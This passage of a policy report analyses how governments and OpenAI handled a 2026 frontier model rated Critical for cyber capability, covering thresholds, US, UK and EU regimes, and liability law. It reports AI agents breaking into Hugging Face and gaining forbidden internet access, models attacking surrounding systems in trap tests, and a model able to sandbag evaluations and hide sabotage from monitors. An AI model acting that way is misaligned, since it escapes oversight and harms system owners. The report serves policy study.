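even if the claim is false, and it is practically 100% if the claim is true. An official who knows this should move from 20% to about 22%. One who takes the announcement for a single test would move to 69%. This is why AISI's publication of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures alongside the Astra models' successes makes the successes more convincing.

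Repetition causes a similar error. If an official hears about the weaker demonstration in the table from three agencies and treats each report as new evidence, the official's belief rises from 20% to 46%, when it should rise only to 27%. The warnings of 2026 were not independent. Several officials were reacting to Mythos Preview, and Horne's April call for ten times the urgency was repeated in May by Anne Keast-Butler, the head of GCHQ, according to KSAT's *UK cyberspying chief says the West is between peace and war* (2026). Horne also signed the Five Eyes statement in June. Agreement among agencies would be stronger evidence if each reported what it had seen for itself.

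Even a small change in belief can change a decision. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a security upgrade will prevent £500,000 of losses next year if the claim is true and £100,000 if it is false. At a 20% belief the upgrade is worth £180,000, at 27% about £209,000, and at 69% about £377,000. An organisation that can buy it for £150,000 should do so without waiting for any demonstration. At £200,000, the weak demonstration is enough to justify the purchase, and at £300,000 only the strong one is. Much of what the agencies recommended, such as closing off systems that don't need to be online, is probably worth doing without a demonstration. Replacing an obsolete system that runs a hospital or a power station costs far more, so the quality of the demonstration matters there.

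## Rules triggered by what a model can do

Regulators can avoid a new argument over every demonstration by deciding in advance which results will count and what must happen next. A capability-triggered rule does this by setting a threshold level of ability, a test of whether a model has reached it, and a duty on the developer if it has.

The threshold, the test and the duty can each go wrong. Testers may interpret the threshold's wording differently, as Irregular and AISI did with "hardened". The test may miss something the model can do. The duty may take effect too late, for instance if it begins at release and the model has already broken into someone's servers during training.

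### How much doubt a rule allows

A lenient rule applies once tests show that a model has passed the threshold. A cautious rule applies unless tests rule that out, which takes far more evidence. Suppose the threshold is success in one attempt out of 20 on a test network. A model exactly at that level would fail 59 times in a row with probability

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

and 58 failures would leave the figure just above 5%. Testers would therefore need 59 straight failures to rule out the threshold with 95% confidence. At $429 each, the median cost of a GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy, those runs would cost about $25,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but the answer would hold only for that network and that scaffold.

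A rule triggered by what a model can do would also assume that the model tried its best when tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to underperform in evaluations, could do so undetected, even by monitors built to catch sandbagging. This does not show that Astra held back in the tests that set its rating. The greater danger is that a later model underperforms and its developer rates it too low.

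### OpenAI's Critical threshold

The best-documented company rule is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
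- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

If a model reaches the High capability level, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI must also protect the model during development, and it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

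*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, described the High threshold as vague and the Critical threshold as sounding extremely high. OpenAI rated a model Critical less than 17 months after publishing the framework.

OpenAI based that rating partly on its expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system. The experts supervised for safety but could not give the model ideas or direct its research. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took over the operating system within 12 hours.

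Two described targets are weak evidence for "many", and Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI evidently chose to be cautious given this doubt, and AISI's December result later supported its decision.

#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It announced stricter isolation, stronger protection for the model's files and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, and it paused any Astra work that did not yet meet the new requirements. On 18 August, some Astra training was running under the new controls while many other workloads were still paused (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

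Whether that counts as halting development depends on how one reads the promise, which lasts only until OpenAI has *specified* adequate safeguards. The company announced new controls on the day it raised the alarm, so the halt arguably ended that same day. On a stricter reading, all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written a Critical standard into its framework. The framework had also said that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August.

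OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the threshold made the company stop, because the pause also followed the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

The threshold did lead to expensive changes. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. OpenAI also built traps from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

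However, some of the new safeguards depend on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra is better than its predecessor, Sol, at controlling what it writes there. In passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 60.9% of the time, against 16.1% for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to hide sabotage, a sensitive monitor with access to both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt, but the company's working system sometimes failed to raise its most urgent alert. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

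OpenAI therefore wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged whether it had met its obligations. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees them. Other developers apply their own rules. In August, Anthropic said its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

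### Release in stages

A developer can also meet its duty by giving different users different levels of access. At launch, Astra would help the public with defensive work such as secure code review but not with creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for approved defenders. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview more tightly, at first letting only its Project Glasswing partners use it.

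How long defenders keep their head start depends partly on the public version's refusals. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5%, if an attacker could make eight independent attempts to get round its safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 51%

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses other filters and bans accounts, so the true figure should be lower. Approved accounts are another weak point, because attackers have already run campaigns using access keys stolen from legitimate customers.

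Staged release also excludes some defenders. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would hinder legitimate work at launch more than it ultimately intended. Someone also has to decide who counts as a trusted defender, and in the United States the government now takes part.

### The United States

#### The June order and the unpublished framework

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets a capability threshold but no compulsory duty. Officials develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and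 help choose those partners. The order rules out any reading that would create compulsory licensing or approval.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft of the order, which Trump rejected in May, allowed up to 90 days of access, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Separately, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

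Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is withheld but not classified. Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Participants need not disclose the results of a review or say that they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

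OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning about it, and on the day of the warning it still described working with government agencies as a future step. The review therefore probably took less than the full 30 days. Nobody has said whether the NSA designated Astra a covered model.

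#### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a one-page accord, which he described as corporate "self-policing". *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. One aim of the controls is to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access.

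The accord is voluntary and has no capability threshold. Its signatories say only that turning it into law may make sense "over time". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which may create legal risk because private plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

#### State laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, is compulsory, but it applies based on computing power. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with heavier duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will impose similar duties and require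 incident reports within 72 hours. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois has added safety audits.

These laws let companies set their own capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California and EU rules. The third of its three cyber tiers repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage upwards, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* omits OpenAI's most demanding commitment, the Preparedness Framework's promise to halt development. OpenAI did not designate the Preparedness Framework as its framework under California law.

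### Britain

Britain has no law triggered by what a model can do, and AISI tests models only when developers agree. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release but, according to the system card, did not have time to finish some of its work on whether monitors could follow the model's reasoning and actions.

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to the Indian newspaper Mint, citing Politico. An American official said the administration wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations had access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra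 before its release in November.

The order of testing matters because AISI publishes much of what it finds and the American government does not. If the American review regularly came first and AISI received models only after release, the public would have less independent evidence when a company decides whether to release a model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines on 2 August 2026, a month before Astra's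 release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which treats cyber offence as one of four systemic risks. The risk is that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by greatly lowering the skill an attacker needs. Signatories define their own tiers of risk and explain in a model report why the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is too high until it adds enough safeguards. It reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months.

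### GPT-6 Astra under each regime

| Regime | Trigger | What it required of OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Critical cyber rating | Halt development until it had specified safeguards; apply them in development and before release | No |
| US order and August framework | Secret threshold set by officials | Nothing; OpenAI submitted the model voluntarily | No |
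| US accord of 29 September | Signature | Nothing; the accord came 26 days after release | No |
| California | Training compute and revenue | Follow its published framework, report on the model, report critical incidents | Yes |
| New York | Training compute and revenue | Nothing before 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Britain | None | Nothing; OpenAI gave AISI access voluntarily | No |
| EU | Mainly training compute | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model, report on it and on serious incidents | Yes |

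The regimes with capability thresholds were voluntary, and the binding ones relied mainly on computing power. The binding regimes account for capability indirectly, through the tiers that each developer defines for itself. No regime required OpenAI to get official permission before release, although the European Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it from the market afterwards.

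Computing power is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is a poor guide to cyber ability. The EU and California would have regulated Astra even if it had been useless at hacking.

### Open-weight models

The 2025 critique of OpenAI's framework expressed fairly little concern about cyber misuse, partly because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. That reason does not apply to open-weight models, which a company cannot withdraw after release.

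This problem may arrive soon. If open-weight models are four to six months behind, as Peter Haigh of the NCSC estimates, they would match September's GPT-6 Astra between January and March 2027, and November's GPT-6.2 Astra between March and May. The gap is wider on AISI's ranges than on its short tasks, so Haigh's looser forecast of sometime in 2027 is safer than either window.

For an open-weight model at that level, only a duty that applies before publication is likely to work, and it might have to be a duty not to publish. The test would also have to be tougher. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its framework calls for testers to retrain the model as an attacker might. The strongest open models now come from Chinese developers, whom American voluntary schemes do not bind. The EU's systemic-risk duties cover open models offered in Europe, but an attacker can download a copy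 from anywhere.

An unprotected rival model could also weaken the rules on closed models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would have to confirm the facts rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If the other developer had no safeguards, even weak ones would meet the last condition.

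Thresholds can still give organisations time to patch vulnerabilities. Four to six months is longer than most sectors take, though far shorter than the average in health care.

### Small models in strong scaffolds

A rule based on training compute would not cover a dangerous system built from a small model and a strong scaffold. A model trained with a thousandth of California's compute threshold is exempt, however well it hacks. The US review has a similar gap. It would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

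Company frameworks are better as written. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model equipped with tools, and the company's testers are supposed to use the best scaffolds available. But a scaffold can improve after the test, and it may be made by someone with no connection to the model's developer. When ARTEX appeared, nobody had to measure what it added to models already on the market.

A rule could instead require testers to repeat their tests whenever a much better scaffold appears, and to judge the model and scaffold together. This would catch gains that a new scaffold gives a known model, but somebody would have to watch for new scaffolds, and a rule for the makers of free software would be hard to enforce.

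### Models that stay inside the company

OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. Under the June order, developers can ask officials about models still in development, but the 30 days of access are tied to a planned release. If a duty depends on release, a company can avoid it by not releasing its most dangerous model.

OpenAI's framework covers internal use, but its requirements depend on a model's rating. It requires safeguards throughout development for a Critical model, while for a High model it requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour only in "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face intrusion during an internal test. It is unclear whether OpenAI regarded such a test as deployment.

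The law also covers some internal models. California requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own use of models and send summaries to the state. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal models in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. Enforcement is harder than for released models because customers and outside researchers cannot test internal ones.

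### Secret thresholds

Officials have two reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Semafor argues that early access gives the government a head start on what is coming, which could help its offensive and defensive operations and is worth keeping private. Secrecy also stops developers from training models on the questions, which protects the test from the memorisation that may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench score.

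That justifies keeping the test questions secret, but it is a weaker reason to keep the threshold secret. Regulators can publish which capabilities trigger a rule without publishing the test. AISI, for example, described Zero Energy's design, objective and results without giving attack instructions. If the threshold is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials set it too high, changed it for a favoured company or applied it at all. For similar reasons, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

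Secrecy may also affect competition. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that critics fear the government is quietly deciding who gets a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, wants a civilian agency that the public can question to do the work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the fact that the NSA's director both oversees the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The proposal would leave the final decision with officials but add federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers, though an extra assessor would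 take up part of a window of at most 30 days. The proposal would also have the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a rural hospital or a small bank could find out how to qualify.

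## Product liability and security duties that already apply

Capability thresholds determine what AI developers must do before an attack. Whether the attacker used AI usually has little effect on who should have prevented the attack or who must pay for the damage.

Up to four parties may be liable to the victim of an attack. The attacker has committed a crime and is liable for the loss, but victims seldom recover money from someone they cannot identify or who lives beyond the reach of their courts. The maker of the breached software may have had a duty to sell a secure product and repair its flaws. The organisation that ran the software may have had a duty to protect its systems and the people whose data it held. The developer of the AI system may be responsible if it should have prevented the misuse, or if its own agent carried out the intrusion.

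Regulators enforce security duties with orders and fines, and the fines go to the state. Victims can claim compensation under liability rules, but only for certain kinds of loss, so a company can pay a large fine while the people it failed to protect receive nothing.

### The European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe*. From December 2027, when the main requirements take effect, makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide free security updates,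 normally for at least five years. Products already on the market by then are exempt from these requirements unless someone modifies them substantially. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty applies only to flaws that have been exploited, so it does not cover most of the thousands that AI models have found, which nobody has attacked. The act exempts volunteers who write free software outside any business, but a company that builds their code into a product will have to check that code and report any flaws to the maintainers, who already struggle with the reports they get.

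The NIS2 Directive covers organisations that run important services in 18 sectors, including energy, health and public administration. They must manage their security risks, including those from suppliers, and their senior managers must approve and oversee the measures they take to do so. The most important organisations face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover. Member states had until October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline.

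Financial firms have had stricter duties since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). They must test their defences, keep a register of their technology suppliers and put security terms in those suppliers' contracts. EU supervisors oversee the most critical suppliers directly. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026) notes that these supervisors have published their first report on major incidents. A bank that builds a service on an AI company's model can therefore make security demands of that company, but DORA does not let the bank make such demands of a company whose model a criminal used to attack it.

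The new Product Liability Directive sets out a right to compensation, which these three laws do not. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness, and it explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies only to products that go on the market after that date, so claims about older software will follow the 1985 rules for years. People in a member state that misses the deadline will also be worse off, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori* (1994) that people cannot enforce an unimplemented directive against a private company.

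The directive removes several of the usual defences. If a product was defective, a criminal's part in the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A manufacturer that failed to supply a necessary security update cannot argue that the flaw appeared after the sale. Manufacturers also cannot exclude this liability by contract. Courts can order manufacturers to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The Cyber Resilience Act may supply many such requirements.

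However, only individuals can claim, not companies. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Stolen money or a leak of private information is not grounds for a claim by itself.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend largely on data protection law and on each country's rules about fault. Italy also has criminal penalties, in force since 30 September 2026, for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI systems.

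### Britain

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is not yet law, would update the 2018 regulations that cover essential services such as energy, water and health. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December.

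The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to data centres and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT, and let regulators impose duties on designated critical suppliers. Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes it as narrower than NIS2 and less prescriptive about the measures that organisations must take. Regulated organisations would have to report incidents that compromised their security even if no service had stopped.

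Some providers would also have to warn customers whom an incident had probably harmed. Customers might not trust these warnings, because a genuine message asking them to change their passwords looks much like phishing. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services, 46% of 1,000 British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine.

AI came into the UK cyber bill late. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reporting cover new kinds of failure in autonomous systems, including contained failures (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). By September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks (Howse, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister promised to consider how the bill could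 better protect essential services (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine reports that he said in a speech that day that this would include the reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added that even incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services. Operators can report what an intruder did to their systems, but only the developer knows what its AI agent was supposed to do and whether it has misbehaved elsewhere.

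A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment left the detail to later regulations, and commentators disagree about what the new clause covers. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by the head of a company that monitors AI agents, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Providing information about near misses would remain voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah pressed the minister for an example of a case the clause would cover, he said he might need to answer by letter.

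Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as granting a much larger power. If an energy company used an AI model, even an open-weight one, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier. Ministers could then inspect the developer, make it test its models and penalise it for refusing. If Smith is right, the amendment addresses much of Polo's criticism. But the power she describes applies only if a regulated service uses the model, so a developer whose model was used only by the attacker might still have no duties.

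Ministers seem reluctant to use so broad a power. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said in early December that Britain could lose access to the best models if the law forced developers to accept testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith raises a similar worry, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no dedicated AI law, so such a law cannot be the only cause of delay.

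The government also plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Eastern Eye's *UK plans ransomware payment ban for hospitals, schools and councils* reports that medium and large businesses would have to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours. Jen Ellis, a cybersecurity consultant, doubted that a ban covering only some organisations would deter criminals. The ban would cut their income only if they could tell which victims were unable to pay and chose not to attack them.

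### The United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to break into a computer intentionally. In June 2026 President Trump told the attorney general to prioritise AI-assisted offences under existing laws, including the use of AI agents to access data illegally, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also lets a victim sue the intruder over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. It expressly rules out claims for negligent software design, so victims cannot use it to sue the maker of the program that let the attacker in.

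Victims who sue the breached organisation usually rely on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and results vary by state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let 62,000 hospital staff sue their employer after criminals used their stolen records to file false tax returns. The court held that the employer had a duty to protect the data it had collected, even from criminals. That year a federal appeals court refused to let banks recover their losses from the supermarket chain Schnucks after thieves stole customers' card data. The banks already had contracts that allocated such losses, and the court would not add a negligence duty.

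American companies also have disclosure duties. Every state requires organisations to tell people about leaks of certain personal data. Listed companies must tell investors about a security incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. In 2022 Congress ordered a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks to the government within 72 hours, but the responsible agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

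| Duty | Who must report | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products | 24 hours | In force since September 2026 |
| NIS2 | Organisations in 18 sectors | 24 hours | Depends on national law |
| DORA | Financial firms | 4 hours after rating an incident major, and at most 24 after discovery | In force since January 2025 |
| British bill | Essential services, some digital and IT providers, data centres | 24 hours | Before Parliament |
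| British ransomware plan | Medium and large businesses | 72 hours | Announced December 2026 |
| US securities rule | Listed companies | Four business days after judging an incident material | In force since December 2023 |

These duties fall on the victim or the maker of the breached product. The developer of an AI model used in the attack has to report only under separate AI laws, such as California's law and the EU AI Act.

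The Biden administration's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed a law that would make software makers liable for insecure products and stop them disclaiming that liability, while protecting firms that followed good practice. Congress never passed such a law. In June 2025 Trump cancelled a separate Biden plan to make federal suppliers submit proof of secure development.

The main objection to such a law is that nobody can write large programs without flaws, so liability for every flaw would punish even careful firms. Bryan Choi, a law professor, answered this in *Crashworthy Code* (2019) by comparing software with cars. Courts accept that cars crash, but expect them to protect the people inside. They could similarly ask whether a program limited the damage when it failed. This standard suits AI-enabled attacks because it would still apply if AI found flaws faster than makers could repair them.

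### Obstacles to suing an AI developer for misuse

The fullest British analysis is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. The taskforce is a panel of judges, lawyers and academics chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. It concluded that English law could generally deal with AI harms without a special regime. The statement does not bind the courts, which have decided few such cases.

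**Whether a model is a product.** The EU's new directive treats most commercial AI as a product. English law is much less favourable to victims. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thought strict liability would apply mainly where AI formed part of a physical product, though the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules. American courts are still deciding. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over her son's death on the basis that a chatbot app was a product. The ruling came before any trial and covered defects in the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would treat AI systems as products nationwide.

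**What counts as a defect.** A model that writes a working exploit has done what the user asked, and a defender may need the same exploit to test a repair. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that the safeguards were defective. GPT-6 Astra's much higher refusal rate in OpenAI's tests shows that stronger refusals were possible by September 2026, but it does not prove that they were practical when GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July. In a 2024 RAND study of American law, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that developers who neglect the industry's leading safety practices may face substantially more liability.

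American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant was careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose that a better filter costs a developer $2 million a year and lowers the chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so it was careless to leave the filter out. If the filter lowers the chance by only 0.1 points, the saving is $500,000 and the developer was not careless. The result depends on how much the model helps attackers, and controlled trials have not yet established that for current agents.

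The taskforce compared an AI developer to a knife manufacturer, which is not normally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's choice breaks the chain of causation. An AI developer would probably be liable only if the system was "obviously dangerous", or if the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as saying that the more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for the developer to be liable.

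The comparison is weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because an AI company, unlike a knife maker, can read its customers' requests, refuse them and close accounts. A company that ignored repeated signs that one customer was attacking hospitals would fall much closer to the taskforce's second exception. American law also protects distant suppliers. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by failing to remove the group's content. The claim was about aiding terrorism, so the case does not decide whether an AI company was careless.

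**Purely financial loss.** Courts limit negligence claims for financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to an English factory. The court awarded the factory £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but refused £1,767 for four more batches the factory could not make while the power was off. Most losses from a cyberattack resemble the claim the court refused. A large claim could depend on whether encrypted files count as damaged property.

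**Contract terms.** Suppliers of software and AI usually cap what they owe their customers, and courts differ on whether to enforce these caps. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), a faulty program overstated a council's population and cost it far more than the contract's £100,000 cap, which the English court held unreasonable. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a bug led a building firm to bid $1.95 million too low, but the Supreme Court of Washington state upheld a clause capping damages at the price of the software. Such caps mostly limit claims by customers, since a stranger attacked by a criminal using AI has not agreed to one.

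### A break-in through a default password

Suppose a dental practice installs a security camera recorder and keeps the default password, which the maker gave every unit. An attacker's AI agent finds the recorder online, moves from it to the practice's computers and locks the files. The practice pays £20,000 for repairs and loses £60,000 of income while closed. The attacker also publishes patients' records and is never found.

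The maker may have broken the law. Britain has banned universal default passwords on consumer smart devices since April 2024, and the Cyber Resilience Act will require secure default settings from December 2027. But any fine would go to the state. California has had a similar password rule since 2020, but it expressly bars private victims from suing under it. The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help the practice either, because it does not cover business losses. A householder whose family photographs were destroyed through the same recorder could claim the cost of restoring them if the recorder went on sale in the EU after 9 December 2026.

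The practice's strongest claim is against the seller, for supplying a recorder unfit for sale. The seller would reply that the buyer was told in the manual to change the password, and might rely on a cap on its liability. A negligence claim against the maker would face the rule limiting recovery for purely financial loss, and a court could also reduce any damages because the practice was partly at fault.

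The patients' position is stronger in the EU than in England. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the organisation holding the data must prove that its security was appropriate, which would be very difficult for a practice that never changed a default password. The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. In *Warren v. DSG Retail* (2021), an English judge threw out claims for negligence and misuse of private information against a hacked retailer because the retailer had not itself misused the data. That left the claim under data protection law.

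So the practice or its insurer bears most of the £80,000 and may also owe its patients compensation, while the maker may pay only a fine. American regulators have had trouble imposing even a fine. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group three times, and one hotel's system used its maker's name as both username and password. A federal court confirmed in 2015 that the Federal Trade Commission could sue over such weak security, but Wyndham's settlement included no fine.

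### A developer's own agent in a stranger's system

When a developer's own agent breaks into a system, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, no criminal's decision interrupts the chain of causation, and the victim can identify someone able to pay. The taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm its AI caused autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* discusses this conclusion alongside the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI would struggle to show that the intrusion was unforeseeable, since weeks earlier its staff had seen agents gain forbidden internet access.

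Developers cannot count on avoiding liability by blaming an AI agent. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes an official of Britain's data protection regulator as saying that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

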